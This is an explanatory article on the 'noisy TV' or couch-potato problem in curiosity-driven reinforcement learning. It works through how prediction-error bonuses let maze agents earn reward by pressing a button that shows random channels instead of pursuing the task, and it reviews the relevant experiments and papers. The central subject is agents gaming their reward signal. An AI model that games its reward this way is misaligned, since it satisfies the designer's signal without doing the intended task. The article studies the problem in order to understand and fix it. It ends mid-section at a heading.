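# Curiosity-driven agents that produce their own novelty: the remote-controlled TV problem

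## Curiosity bonuses and the television with a remote control

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives an observation (such as a frame of a video game), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to pick actions that lead to more reward. Curiosity-driven agents get a second kind of reward, either in addition to the first or in place of it. Their own learning system computes it, usually from how novel or surprising the latest observation was, and researchers call it an intrinsic reward, a curiosity bonus or an exploration bonus. The bonus is meant to push the agent into places it has not seen yet, but a well-known flaw is that the agent can also earn it by repeating an action with a random result. In the standard example, an agent stops exploring a maze once it has a television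 and a remote control.

### Why designers add a bonus

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on rewards, but in many tasks they are sparse, meaning that nearly every step earns zero. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares this to looking for a favourite cheese in a maze-like supermarket with no sign of whether you are getting closer. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room maze in the shooter *Doom*, where the agent gets +1 only for finding a vest. Episodes end after 2,100 steps, and the shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350. An agent that starts out moving at random can go many episodes without reaching the vest, and until it does, every step earns zero, so it can't learn from the reward which steps are better.

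The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the usual test of this difficulty. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) noted in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most published agents averaged a score close to zero. Their own agent, which received a novelty bonus, learned to get through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames of training.

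*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual recipe:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta \, i_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $i_t$ is the bonus, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer picks. The sum is no longer sparse, so a standard algorithm can learn from it, but the algorithm cannot separate the task reward from the bonus.

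In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the bonus alone, across 54 environments. One version of their agent, which never saw the score, still collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. They suspect that game designers put new things on the way to the points, so seeking surprise often leads to playing well. A bonus for surprise works in many environments, but it fails in a particular way.

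### Prediction error as a bonus

The bonus at the centre of the television problem is prediction-error curiosity. The agent carries a learned model of what its actions do. At each step it has an observation $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the model gives a probability to each possible next observation, or rather to a summary of it, $\phi(x_{t+1})$, which the field calls its features. Then the real next observation arrives, and the bonus is

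$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

This quantity is called the surprisal. If the model gave the outcome probability 1, the surprisal is zero. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 for an outcome with probability 1/2 and about 4.6 for one with probability 1/100. After awarding the bonus, the system trains the model on what just happened, so that the same outcome will be less surprising next time.

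In practice the model is usually a neural network $f$ that outputs one guess instead of a whole distribution, and the bonus is the squared distance between the guess and the truth:

$$\|f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\|_2^2$$

If we treat the guess as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log probability equals this squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant.

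The agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) therefore learns to find large prediction errors, while the model learns to reduce them. In a corridor that behaves the same way on every visit, the error and the bonus both shrink as the model learns. The agent then explores because it can earn more reward from something less familiar.

Performance depends heavily on the choice of $\phi$. The simplest option is to predict the raw pixels, but Burda and colleagues found that this did badly in every environment where they compared feature types. They got much better results with random features, where $\phi$ is a neural network that keeps its random initial weights. These features summarize the image crudely, but they don't change while the model learns to predict them.

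Pathak and colleagues had instead trained the features, in a method they called the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). One network takes the features of two successive observations and predicts the agent's action between them. This inverse dynamics task favours features that help identify the action and doesn't require them to keep any other information. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction times a constant. Pathak and colleagues wanted the bonus to be unaffected by things like leaves moving in a breeze, which make no difference to the agent and whose exact positions nobody can predict.

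Some bonuses use visit counts instead of predictions of what an action will do. The designer keeps a count $N$ of how often the agent has been in each state and gives the agent a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks with every return. Raw counts are of little use when observations are images, because hardly any image recurs exactly. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with pseudo-counts. They fit a model of how probable each observation is, and infer a count from how much that probability rises after one more sighting.

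*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND). RND trains a network $\hat{g}$ to copy the output of a fixed random network $g$ on the observations the agent has met. The bonus is the remaining error, $\|\hat{g}(x) - g(x)\|^2$, which tends to be large for observations unlike those in the training data. RND is easy to confuse with prediction using random features because both use an untrained network, but the latter forecasts what comes next, while RND predicts a fixed function of an observation it already has.

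### What learning removes and what it leaves

A prediction can be wrong because the model has not seen enough data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). A model that has never seen a fair coin flipped may be wrong about it in many ways, but a few hundred flips will correct that. Once the model has learned that heads comes up half the time, more data won't help it predict the next flip. The error that remains is called the noise floor.

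A prediction-error bonus reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but only the epistemic part helps guide exploration. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as separating novelty from noise. This is difficult because the agent receives a single number, which doesn't show whether an error came from an unexplored room or a coin toss.

The two are also less clearly separated in practice than in their definitions. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list two more sources of prediction error. The model may be too limited or lack information it needs, and the training procedure may fail to find a good model even where one exists. In their large-scale study, they also point out that the problem can arise in an environment that isn't truly random. A simulator, for example, normally picks its "random" channel using a deterministic number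 generator. The sequence is predictable in principle, but no practical curiosity model will learn to predict it, so it is noise to the agent.

### Where the noise comes from

How the randomness reaches the agent matters a good deal. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish randomness that is independent of the agent's behavior, randomness that depends on the state of the world, and randomness that depends on the agent's action.

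Passive noise is present whatever the agent does. Pathak and colleagues tested ICM against it by replacing part of the image in their *Doom* maze with noise the agent could not influence. Such noise adds roughly the same error to every step, so it may obscure the differences that matter, but it does not make one action look better than another.

Other noise comes from a particular place or object, so the agent can choose to be near it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30 by 30 grid in which movement is fully predictable but the cells in the right half emit random observations. An agent can collect surprise by staying on the right. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) similarly uses a four-room maze where the observation in one room includes an extra number, redrawn at every step. An agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times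 as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained with SGCRL, a goal-directed method. The location of the noise therefore matters even when the bonus has a deterministic prediction target, because each new number makes the observation look new.

Action-triggered noise appears only when the agent takes a particular action. Jarrett and colleagues give the example of a layer of random pixels that the agent can call up. If the action works everywhere, the agent can get the noise without travelling.

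Pathak and colleagues instead distinguish between things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that affect it, and things that fit neither description. They want the features to keep the first two groups and drop the third. Leaves moving in the wind clearly belong in the third group. A television with a remote is harder to place, because the agent controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to.

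### The maze, the goal and the remote

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the thought experiment with an agent in a three-dimensional maze that contains a goal worth a large reward. The agent also has a remote control for a television, and every press brings up a random image, say from a fixed set.

Suppose each button press shows one of ten equally likely channels. After a few hundred presses, the agent has seen every channel many times and none is new in the everyday sense, but its model's best guess about which comes next is still wrong nine times out of ten. The bonus for exploring the maze falls as the rooms become familiar, while the bonus for pressing the button stops falling once the model has learned what the channels look like. If the agent has not yet found the goal, pressing the button can become its best known source of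 reward.

Savinov and Lillicrap conclude from a thought experiment that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. The effect was somewhat weaker when Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The designer rewarded surprise and the agent found an easy way to get it, so the learning algorithm has not malfunctioned. Savinov and colleagues even allow that channel switching might be called "curious", and object only that it does not help with the task.

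### From white noise to the couch potato

Concern about noise long predates the remote-controlled TV. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restates a scheme from another of his papers, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), that rewards the controller whenever the world model's expectations disagree with reality. As the model improves, the reward for a familiar situation should disappear, and the controller should get "bored" and move on. But in a partly random environment, he points out, the controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because the reward keeps coming even though the model cannot be expected to improve. He proposes rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. Both rules are still used as baselines, and *Curiosity-Critic* runs both on its half-random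 grid.

The screen came later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), where Schmidhuber imagined an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise, whose data are unpredictable but uninteresting. His 2010 paper, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, has a variant with boxes. Red boxes contain a new pattern that the agent can learn, and blue boxes contain a white noise generator. Opening a blue box is fairly close to pressing a button. Pathak and colleagues credit the 2010 paper with the example of a television showing white noise, but in their version the agent only watches.

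In 2018, Burda and colleagues called the noisy-TV problem "a common thought experiment" and gave their agent an action that changed the channel. Savinov's paper from the same year uses "couch-potato" to describe an agent that repeats an action with unpredictable results for the bonus instead of exploring or doing the task. Its abstract calls these issues "known", so the phrase may already have been in circulation. The term "procrastination" comes from a blog post that Savinov and Lillicrap published that October.

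Noise still hampers curiosity methods, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration in its presence as "an open problem". The remote control is a more specific case because the agent both produces the randomness and collects the bonus. Burda and colleagues write that such an agent "can reward itself without making any actual progress". When does an agent make noise to earn its bonus, and what stops it?

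## Why pressing the button keeps paying

When a button has a random result, the bonus for pressing it falls only to the noise floor. That floor depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, and we can calculate it exactly for a bonus based on surprisal.

### The limit is the entropy

Suppose a press leads to outcome $y$ with true probability $p(y)$, and the agent's model gives that outcome probability $q(y)$. Over many presses, the average surprisal is

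$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when the model is perfect. The term before it is the entropy of the outcome, which doesn't depend on $q$, so learning cannot change it.

A perfect model therefore leaves the agent with an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition. Burda and colleagues make this point in their large-scale study and add that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Jarrett and colleagues call these "stochastic traps" and note that even infinite experience would not bring the bonus to zero. They would like to reward only the KL term, which vanishes as the agent learns how the world works. But the agent can't subtract the entropy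 from its bonus, because it doesn't know the entropy.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with $K$ equally likely outcomes has an entropy of $\log_2 K$ bits, and a certain outcome has none. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives one bit for two equally likely outcomes and about 3.32 bits for ten. Uneven odds lower the entropy. For example, a button that shows one channel nine times in ten and another channel the rest of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

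### A worked example: sixteen channels and nine rooms

As a hypothetical example, suppose each press shows one of 16 equally likely channels. A model with the correct odds assigns each channel probability 1/16, so the curiosity bonus is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits on every press. If the model has to learn the odds by counting channels, the bonus is slightly higher at first, but after 1,000 presses the expected excess on the next press is only about 0.01 bits.

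Each of the other nine rooms in the maze gives 10 bits on the first visit, with the amount halving on each return. One room therefore gives less than $10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 20$ bits in total, and all nine together give less than 180. Forty-five button presses give 180 bits, so an agent that has pressed the button that many times has more than an agent that only explores can ever collect.

Most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, pressing the button forever is worth $4/(1-0.99) = 400$ bits, while circling the nine rooms forever, at one room per step, is worth about 159 bits.

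The best plan is instead to visit every room twice and then press the button forever, which is worth about 460 bits. The first visit to a room yields 10 bits and the second yields 5, both more than a press, but the third yields less. So the bonus gives an agent that has these values in advance a reason to explore before it settles on the button. A learning agent doesn't have the values for unvisited rooms, and this matters a lot.

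A task reward does not necessarily stop the agent from pressing the button. Suppose the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal that ends the episode, and the designer multiplies the bonus by $\beta = 0.01$. Pressing forever is worth 4, while the goal is worth at most 1. For a goal 100 steps away to be worth more than the button, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.0009. But then the first visit to a new room is worth less than 0.01, so lowering $\beta$ weakens the incentive to explore as well as the incentive to press.

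### Other bonuses on the same television

The calculations below compare surprisal with other bonuses for pressing the button on two televisions. One has 16 equally likely channels. The other shows 200 new pixels at every press, each independently black or white with equal probability, like the noise in the grid of *Curiosity-Critic*. $T$ is the number of presses so far.

| Bonus | 16 fixed channels | 200 fresh random pixels |
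|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under a perfect model | 4 bits | 200 bits |
| Squared error of the best single guess | 0.94 (one-hot channels) | 50 |
| $1/\sqrt{N}$, counting each picture | about $\sqrt{16/T}$ | 1 |
| RND error | falls towards zero | may stay high |
| $1/\sqrt{N}$, counting presses in one place, whatever the screen shows | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |

For the squared error, give each of $K$ channels a one-hot code, a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in that channel's position and 0 everywhere else. The best single guess is $1/K$ in every position, and its squared distance from the truth is

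$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\frac{1}{K^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

This never falls with practice either, but it hardly grows with the number of channels. Going from 16 channels to 1,000 raises it from 0.94 to 0.999, while the entropy rises from 4 bits to almost 10.

On raw pixels, the squared error depends on how much the possible pictures differ. The best guess for a pixel that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so each pixel contributes 0.25 and 200 pixels contribute 50. (*Curiosity-Critic* uses the unsquared distance, which gives a noise floor of about 7.07.) If a single coin flip instead turns all 200 pixels black or all of them white, the entropy falls from 200 bits to one, but the squared error is still 50. A bonus based on this error therefore favours large changes to the picture, even when they carry little information.

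A count-based bonus, by contrast, shrinks as channels repeat. Suppose the agent gets $1/\sqrt{N}$ the $N$th time it sees a channel. After $T$ presses it has seen each of $K$ channels about $T/K$ times and collected about $2\sqrt{T/K}$ from each, for a total of about $2\sqrt{KT}$. With 16 channels and 10,000 presses, the total is roughly 800 and the next press adds about 0.04. The total keeps growing, but ever more slowly, so a less familiar corridor eventually gives a larger bonus. In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues also mention a bonus of $1/N$, which shrinks faster and would total only about 112 over the same 10,000 presses.

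Counting exactly how often each picture has appeared no longer protects the agent when every press makes a new picture. A screen of 200 black-or-white pixels can show $2^{200}$ patterns, so the agent will practically never see one twice, and the count for each stays at 1.

RND is harder to classify. Its predictor has to copy a fixed function of the picture, so randomness alone doesn't keep the prediction error high, and on 16 channels the error should fade once the predictor has learned 16 pictures. In principle, it could learn the function on random pixels too, but Jarrett and colleagues warn that if the noise is diffuse enough, the predictor may never learn it well. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested something close to this. Its agent carried a television through a maze and could turn left, turn right, move forward or watch the television, which showed a new white-noise image each time. The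 noise was the main source of intrinsic reward for the RND agent.

Not every intrinsic reward pays for entropy. Empowerment, which Belikov reviews, measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)$$

Here $H(S'\mid s)$ is the entropy of the next state before we know the action, and $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is the entropy that remains once we know it. The second quantity is the limit of the surprisal bonus, but this measure subtracts it. If an agent presses the random 16-channel button or waits, with equal probability, the measure is about 0.83 bits. It would be 1 bit if the button always moved to the next channel.

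### Noise after every action and noise after one

Many learning algorithms make an action more likely when its advantage is positive. The advantage is the expected total reward after taking the action minus the expected total reward when the agent chooses as it usually does.

If the television changes channel at every step, whatever the agent does, and each change gives a reward of 4 bits, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value of every action rises by the same 400 bits. The advantages don't change, so neither does the agent's choice.

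If only the button changes the channel and the agent presses it with probability $p$, the agent's average bonus from the television is $4p$ bits a step. Pressing yields $4(1-p)$ bits more than this average, and every other action yields $4p$ bits less. For an agent choosing at random among four actions, the difference is +3 bits for the button and −1 bit for each of the others. The algorithm will make pressing more likely, and keep doing so until something else gives more reward.

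Savinov and colleagues built both kinds of television into a simulated maze, as a screen on the agent's head-on display. In one version the noise changed at every step, and in the other it changed only when the agent used a special action. Almost every method they tried did worse with either kind of noise, even though noise the agent doesn't control should cancel out of the advantages.

Part of the reason is that noise averages out only over many samples. If a quarter of all frames contain a burst of noise worth 50, and one action is truly better than another by 1, the agent would need about 940 samples of each action just to bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to the size of the difference itself.

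The cancellation also assumes that every action leaves the agent with the same number of steps remaining. If episodes can end, a constant bonus rewards staying alive. An agent with a passive television worth 4 bits a step could lose 400 bits by taking an exit that ends the episode with 100 steps left. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in some games, such as *Breakout*, and that a constant negative reward makes the agent try to end the episode quickly, so they removed the end-of-episode signal from their experiments.

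Jarrett and colleagues compared passive and action-triggered noise in a small maze where the agent sees a 5 by 5 patch around itself. They measured how many of four checkpoints the agent reached in 500 steps. Without added noise, all the methods reached all four, including RND and BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error method that forecasts features its own network learns. When the researchers added a layer of random pixels to a quarter of the frames, regardless of the action, RND and BYOL-Explore both did worse. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the size of the noise, which covered the whole view and outweighed every other change in the maze.

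In another version, the noise layer appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore immediately got stuck choosing that action, and RND's performance also fell sharply. With passive noise, three quarters of the frames are clean no matter what the agent does, but when an action triggers the noise, the number of clean frames depends on the agent's policy. Action-triggered noise also gave the agent a reason to keep choosing a useless action. Passive noise had already done a lot of damage here, though, so the experiment does not show that noise is dangerous only when an action produces it.

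*Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports a similar pattern in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. The existing methods it tested explored less when a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and did particularly badly when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. This difference is weaker evidence for the advantage argument than it may seem, because the two conditions differed in much more than whether an action set off the noise. The wall filled only part of the view, and only in one room, while the photograph replaced the whole view.

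A television that runs by itself in one room is an intermediate case, because the agent cannot change the channel but can choose whether to walk to the room and see the noise. In the worked example, the television gives a reward of 4 bits per step, and its value is 400 bits for an agent already in the room and about 362 bits for an agent ten steps away. At that distance, the value of a step towards the television is about 7 bits higher than that of a step away from it.

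The room differs from a remote control mainly in how easily the agent discovers that its actions lead to novelty. The agent has to reach the room first, and the learning algorithm then has to credit a chain of ten steps for what happened at the end. A button that works everywhere is always one random action away. Sticky actions, where a game sometimes repeats the previous action, are another mixed case, because the amount of randomness they cause depends on what the agent does.

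### Scoring a random outcome

Making the bonus depend on the action does not by itself keep the agent pressing the button. For example, a count of state–action pairs gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. If the state records only where the agent is standing, every press in the same spot raises the same count. After 10,000 presses, the agent has collected about 200 in total and gets 0.01 for the next one, even though the button's result is as random as ever.

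If the state also includes the current channel, pressing the button on channel 3 and pressing it on channel 7 count as separate state-action pairs. With 16 channels, the bonus still fades, but more slowly, and the total after 10,000 presses is again about 800. If the state includes fresh random pixels, every pair is new and the bonus never fades.

RND and picture counts don't take the action as input, but they can still trap the agent by continuing to reward it for pictures that never repeat. In all these cases, the problem is that the reward for random outcomes does not shrink as the agent sees more of them. The action matters because it lets the agent decide when to get another random outcome.

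*Curiosity-Critic* provides a fairly direct test. In the left half of its half-random grid, each cell shows a fixed pattern that a model can learn. Two agents used the same RND bonus rule, but one applied it to the agent's row and column and the other to the pixels. After 35,000 steps, the first agent's world model had an average error of 2.22 on the learnable half, compared with 6.84 for the second agent's and 2.35 for a random walk. The first agent spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, while the second drifted into the noise.

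On the same grid, an agent rewarded by visit counts finished with an error of 5.59, far worse than the random walk, so a bonus that takes no account of random pixels can still be a poor guide for training a model. *Curiosity-Critic* remarks that counts spread visits over all the cells, whether or not they are learnable. But a random walk also ignores what is learnable, so this can't be the whole explanation.

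### How learning closes the loop

So far we have treated the agent's policy as fixed, but during training it changes along with the model. In Jarrett and colleagues' formulation, the policy is trained to increase the prediction error and the model is trained to reduce it, which the model can do only where the world is predictable.

At first the agent presses the button by chance. The press earns a high bonus, so the learning algorithm makes pressing more likely, and the next batch of experience contains more presses. Meanwhile, the bonuses in the nearby corridors shrink as the model learns those corridors, so pressing the button becomes even more rewarding by comparison.

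Pressing the button also leaves less time for other experience. For example, an agent that picks evenly among four actions spends 750 of every 1,000 steps on something other than the button. If it starts pressing the button 95% of the time, only 50 steps are left, and it learns about the maze fifteen times more slowly. Exploration may not stop completely, because an agent whose policy keeps some randomness will still sometimes wander off.

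The agent doesn't leave the button for rooms it has never seen, however large their bonuses, because it estimates rewards from what it has tried. In the nine-room example, the best plan was to explore first, but only an agent that already knew the rewards could follow it. A learning agent compares the button with the corridors it knows, whose bonuses have mostly faded, and doesn't account for the 10 bits it would get in the next room.

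Even a low noise floor can be enough to keep an agent pressing the button, provided it outlasts the other bonuses. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues rescaled the advantages in every batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training more stable, but it also means that only relative sizes matter. If an agent trained on the bonus alone gets 0.04 for the button and nothing for anything else, the rescaled advantages are the same as if the bonus for the button had been 4.

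In *Curiosity-Critic*, the agent whose bonus was the plain prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half of the grid within the first few thousand steps. At the end, its model's average error there was 7.11. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07 on any black-and-white pattern, so the model was no better than that. A visit to the learnable half would therefore have earned about as large a bonus as the noise, at least at first, but the agent no longer went there.

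In that grid, the agent found noise by moving around. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, instead gave agents in grid worlds with four or six rooms an action, "done", that only made noise. Choosing it filled about half of the next observation with random values. Without the noise, an agent with a squared-error bonus visited more states than one with no bonus. When "done" produced noise, it visited far fewer. Because the action had no other effect, the bonus was the agent's only reason to learn it.

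### The same floor without randomness

A limited model or missing information can also keep predictions wrong, even when nothing in the world is random.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the expected squared prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is how far the model's average prediction, taken over the data it might have seen, is from the correct answer. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which data the model saw. They argue that a curious agent should look for high variance, since more experience can reduce it.

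A simple example of bias is a lamp that lights up when exactly one of two switches is on. If all four switch settings are equally common, a model that can only add up weighted inputs can do no better than guess 0.5 every time. Its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains, although a two-line rule would predict the lamp perfectly. An agent that gets its bonus from this model's error can keep flipping the switches as if they were a remote control.

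Partial observability, where the agent doesn't see everything that matters, can also keep the bonus from disappearing, even when nothing is random. Suppose the button steps a television through a fixed loop of 32 pictures in which each of 16 channels appears twice, followed by a different channel each time. A model given only the current channel can narrow the next one down to two equally likely candidates, so every press gives a bonus of one bit, however long the model trains. If the model is also given the previous channel, the two channels together identify the place in the loop, and the bonus falls to zero.

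## The television experiment in a maze, and why controllable features did not help

Burda and colleagues did not see random outcomes trap their agents in the games they tried, so they built an environment where this should happen. They added a television, and an action that changes its channel, to a maze that curious agents could already solve. They report the result in one paragraph, in milder terms than some retellings.

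### The maze with and without a television

The maze has nine rooms and runs in the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and has four actions: move forward, look 15 degrees left, look 15 degrees right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and zero for every other step.

Burda and colleagues first tested agents in the maze without the television. An agent with only the task reward never found the goal. Two other agents also got a prediction-error bonus, one using inverse dynamics features and the other using random features. Both typically learned to reach the goal every time.

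The television came with a fifth action, which switched it to a random channel. Burda and colleagues compared both kinds of features with and without it, and report that it "drastically slows down learning". But they add that with a long enough run, "the agents do sometimes converge to getting the extrinsic reward consistently". (The extrinsic reward is the +1 at the goal.)

The television delayed success, and may have prevented it in some runs, but it did not trap every agent permanently. How often agents recovered is unclear. The paper's default is three runs per learning curve, which would make only six runs with the television. Each curve is also an average, so one that levels off at two thirds could come from two agents that always reach the goal and one that never does, or from three agents that each reach it two times in three.

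The training procedure suggests one reason why agents could recover, though this is a guess, since Burda and colleagues don't explain the recoveries. They ran 32 copies of the maze in parallel and collected 512 steps from each at a time, or 16,384 steps per batch. They used longer stretches here than in their other experiments so that the network could quickly pick up on the rare reward. Only one copy has to reach the goal for the +1 to enter the data. If the policy keeps some randomness, a copy will occasionally wander away from the television, and over a long run some of those walks should end at the goal.

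### What the experiment leaves open

Neither the paper nor the project page of Burda and colleagues specifies whether the button works throughout the maze or only near the television. The readme that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) published with their code only gives a command for training on the Atari game *Breakout*.

Even if the button works everywhere, the agent sees the maze from where it stands, so a press can only increase its model's prediction error when the screen is in view. Savinov and colleagues, by contrast, put their noise on a display that the agent carried. The television in the Unity maze combines two cases from the previous section, because the agent has to find the source of noise before it can gain anything by triggering it.

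Burda and colleagues also don't report the weight of the bonus in the maze, though they multiplied the bonus by 0.01 in a side experiment on five Atari games. Without the maze weight, we can't work out whether reaching the goal was worth more than pressing the button to an agent that knew about both.

The experiment has no passive control, meaning a television that changes channel by itself. The two mazes differ in several ways, because only one has a television, its pictures change at random, and the agent triggers the changes. A self-running television would have helped to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the random pictures. A button that stepped through the channels in a fixed order would have shown how much of the delay came from randomness. Some of the delay may have come from simply having a fifth action. Even a useless one slows exploration a little, because an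 agent that picks evenly among five actions moves forward on a fifth of its steps instead of a quarter.

Burda and colleagues measured task reward, but they don't report how long the agents spent at the television or how often they pressed the button. We would expect an agent that keeps switching channels to learn slowly, but a noisier training signal could also slow learning. Even an agent that reaches the goal every time may not have lost interest in the television, because it could switch channels for a while at the start of each episode and still have enough time to reach the goal.

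*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) reports a similar experiment, also in a Unity maze where pressing a button brings up random images on a television. A prediction-error agent did worse than one rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble of models, although the two did about equally well without the television.

### How "sometimes" became "forever"

Two of the original researchers, Burda and Edwards, give the mildest retelling in OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*. They compare the agent to a gambler at a slot machine and write that it "sometimes gets trapped by its curiosity". They keep the qualifier "sometimes" but leave out the remote control, describing the maze as having "a TV playing random channels", which sounds like a television that runs by itself.

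The news site Quartz went further with its headline, *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, and reported that the stream of new images made the television "irresistible". In the same article, however, Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said that the agent could sometimes pull itself away, but only when its surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on television. This fits the idea that bonuses compete, and that the agent leaves when something else offers a larger bonus than another press. His account also implies that the researchers watched agents at the television, though the paper gives no figures on this.

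The word "forever" seems to come from the thought experiment. Edwards used it when he explained to Quartz why static would hold a curious agent's attention, and Savinov and Lillicrap used it for their imagined agent with a remote control. A reader of their post could easily mistake this prediction for an experimental result, because the thought experiment comes right after a sentence about what Burda and colleagues had shown, and next to an animation from one of Pathak's videos with a caption stating that the agent "gets stuck when it encounters TV".

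The agent in the thought experiment compares a constant bonus with shrinking ones and always takes the larger. The agents in the maze, however, had a policy with some randomness and a task reward to find, and some of them found it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a remote-controlled television can make exploration much slower, but not that a curious agent never stops watching.

### The promise of inverse dynamics features

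The result for inverse dynamics features needs more explanation than the result for random features. A random network has no mechanism for ignoring a television, but Pathak and colleagues designed inverse dynamics features to ignore irrelevant noise.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" argued that training a network to infer the agent's action does not push it to encode anything the agent's actions do not influence, and concluded that the agent "will receive no rewards for reaching environmental states that are inherently unpredictable". This does not follow, because the agent's button press changes the picture on the television even though the new picture is inherently unpredictable.

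Their test could not reveal this gap because it used only passive noise. They filled a fixed region of the agent's view in *Doom*, 40% of the image, with white noise and started the agent 270 steps from the vest. The agent with inverse dynamics features got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels had solved the same task without noise but did much worse with it.

This is decent evidence that the features helped against passive noise. It doesn't show that they removed all of it, because a small residue of passive noise doesn't favour any one action over another. If a small residue appeared only after a button press, it would favour pressing the button.

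*Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours* (2023) still uses an inverse dynamics model against noisy televisions, but claims more narrowly that the model should help with noise in transitions that the agent's actions might not affect. This does not cover a remote-controlled television, because the agent's actions change what is on the screen.

### How the channel gets into the features

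Suppose an agent stands in front of a television and either presses the button or waits, with equal probability. Pressing the button shows one of $K$ channels at random, possibly the same one again, and waiting leaves the picture unchanged. The inverse model receives the features of the observations before and after the action, and predicts which action the agent took.

The model predicts the agent's action correctly only half the time, no better than chance, if the features leave out the screen. If they include the channel, it can compare the pictures before and after the action. A change proves that the agent pressed the button, and when nothing changes, waiting is the better guess. With two channels, half of all presses change the picture, so the model is right 75% of the time. With 16 channels, 15 out of 16 presses change the picture, and accuracy rises to 97%. The 16-channel screen then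 carries about 0.83 bits of information about the action, the same as the empowerment calculated for this button.

So training rewards features that register a change of picture, but each set of features describes only one observation. If channels 3 and 7 have the same features, a press that switches from 3 to 7 looks exactly like waiting. To register every change, the features need a different value for every channel. The forward model then can't predict which value will follow a press.

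The features don't have to catch every change, though. They could sort the 16 channels into a few equal groups, for example dark pictures and bright ones, and register only a change of group:

| Groups the features tell apart | Correct guesses by the inverse model | Surprisal after each press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (screen ignored) | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 1 bit |
| 4 | 87.5% | 2 bits |
| 8 | 93.75% | 3 bits |
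| 16 (every channel) | 96.9% | 4 bits |

Each doubling of the number of groups halves the number of presses the model misses and adds one bit to the permanent bonus. Training on the inverse task moves the features down this table, which raises the bonus for the button.

For a television with thousands of photographs, the features could encode only average brightness and still reveal nearly every press, because two photographs rarely have exactly the same brightness. Leaving out almost everything else about the photograph would make the noise floor much lower than for raw pixels. But the brightness of the next photograph is still random, and even a low noise floor can be enough to keep the agent at the television once the bonuses in the rest of the maze have faded.

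Adding channels to the television therefore makes the problem worse in two ways. The pictures become harder to predict, and they also become better evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training on the inverse task more strongly encourages the features to encode them. Leaves in a breeze are just as hard to predict, but the inverse task doesn't encourage the features to encode them because they give no evidence about the action.

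### When a feature could detect the press alone

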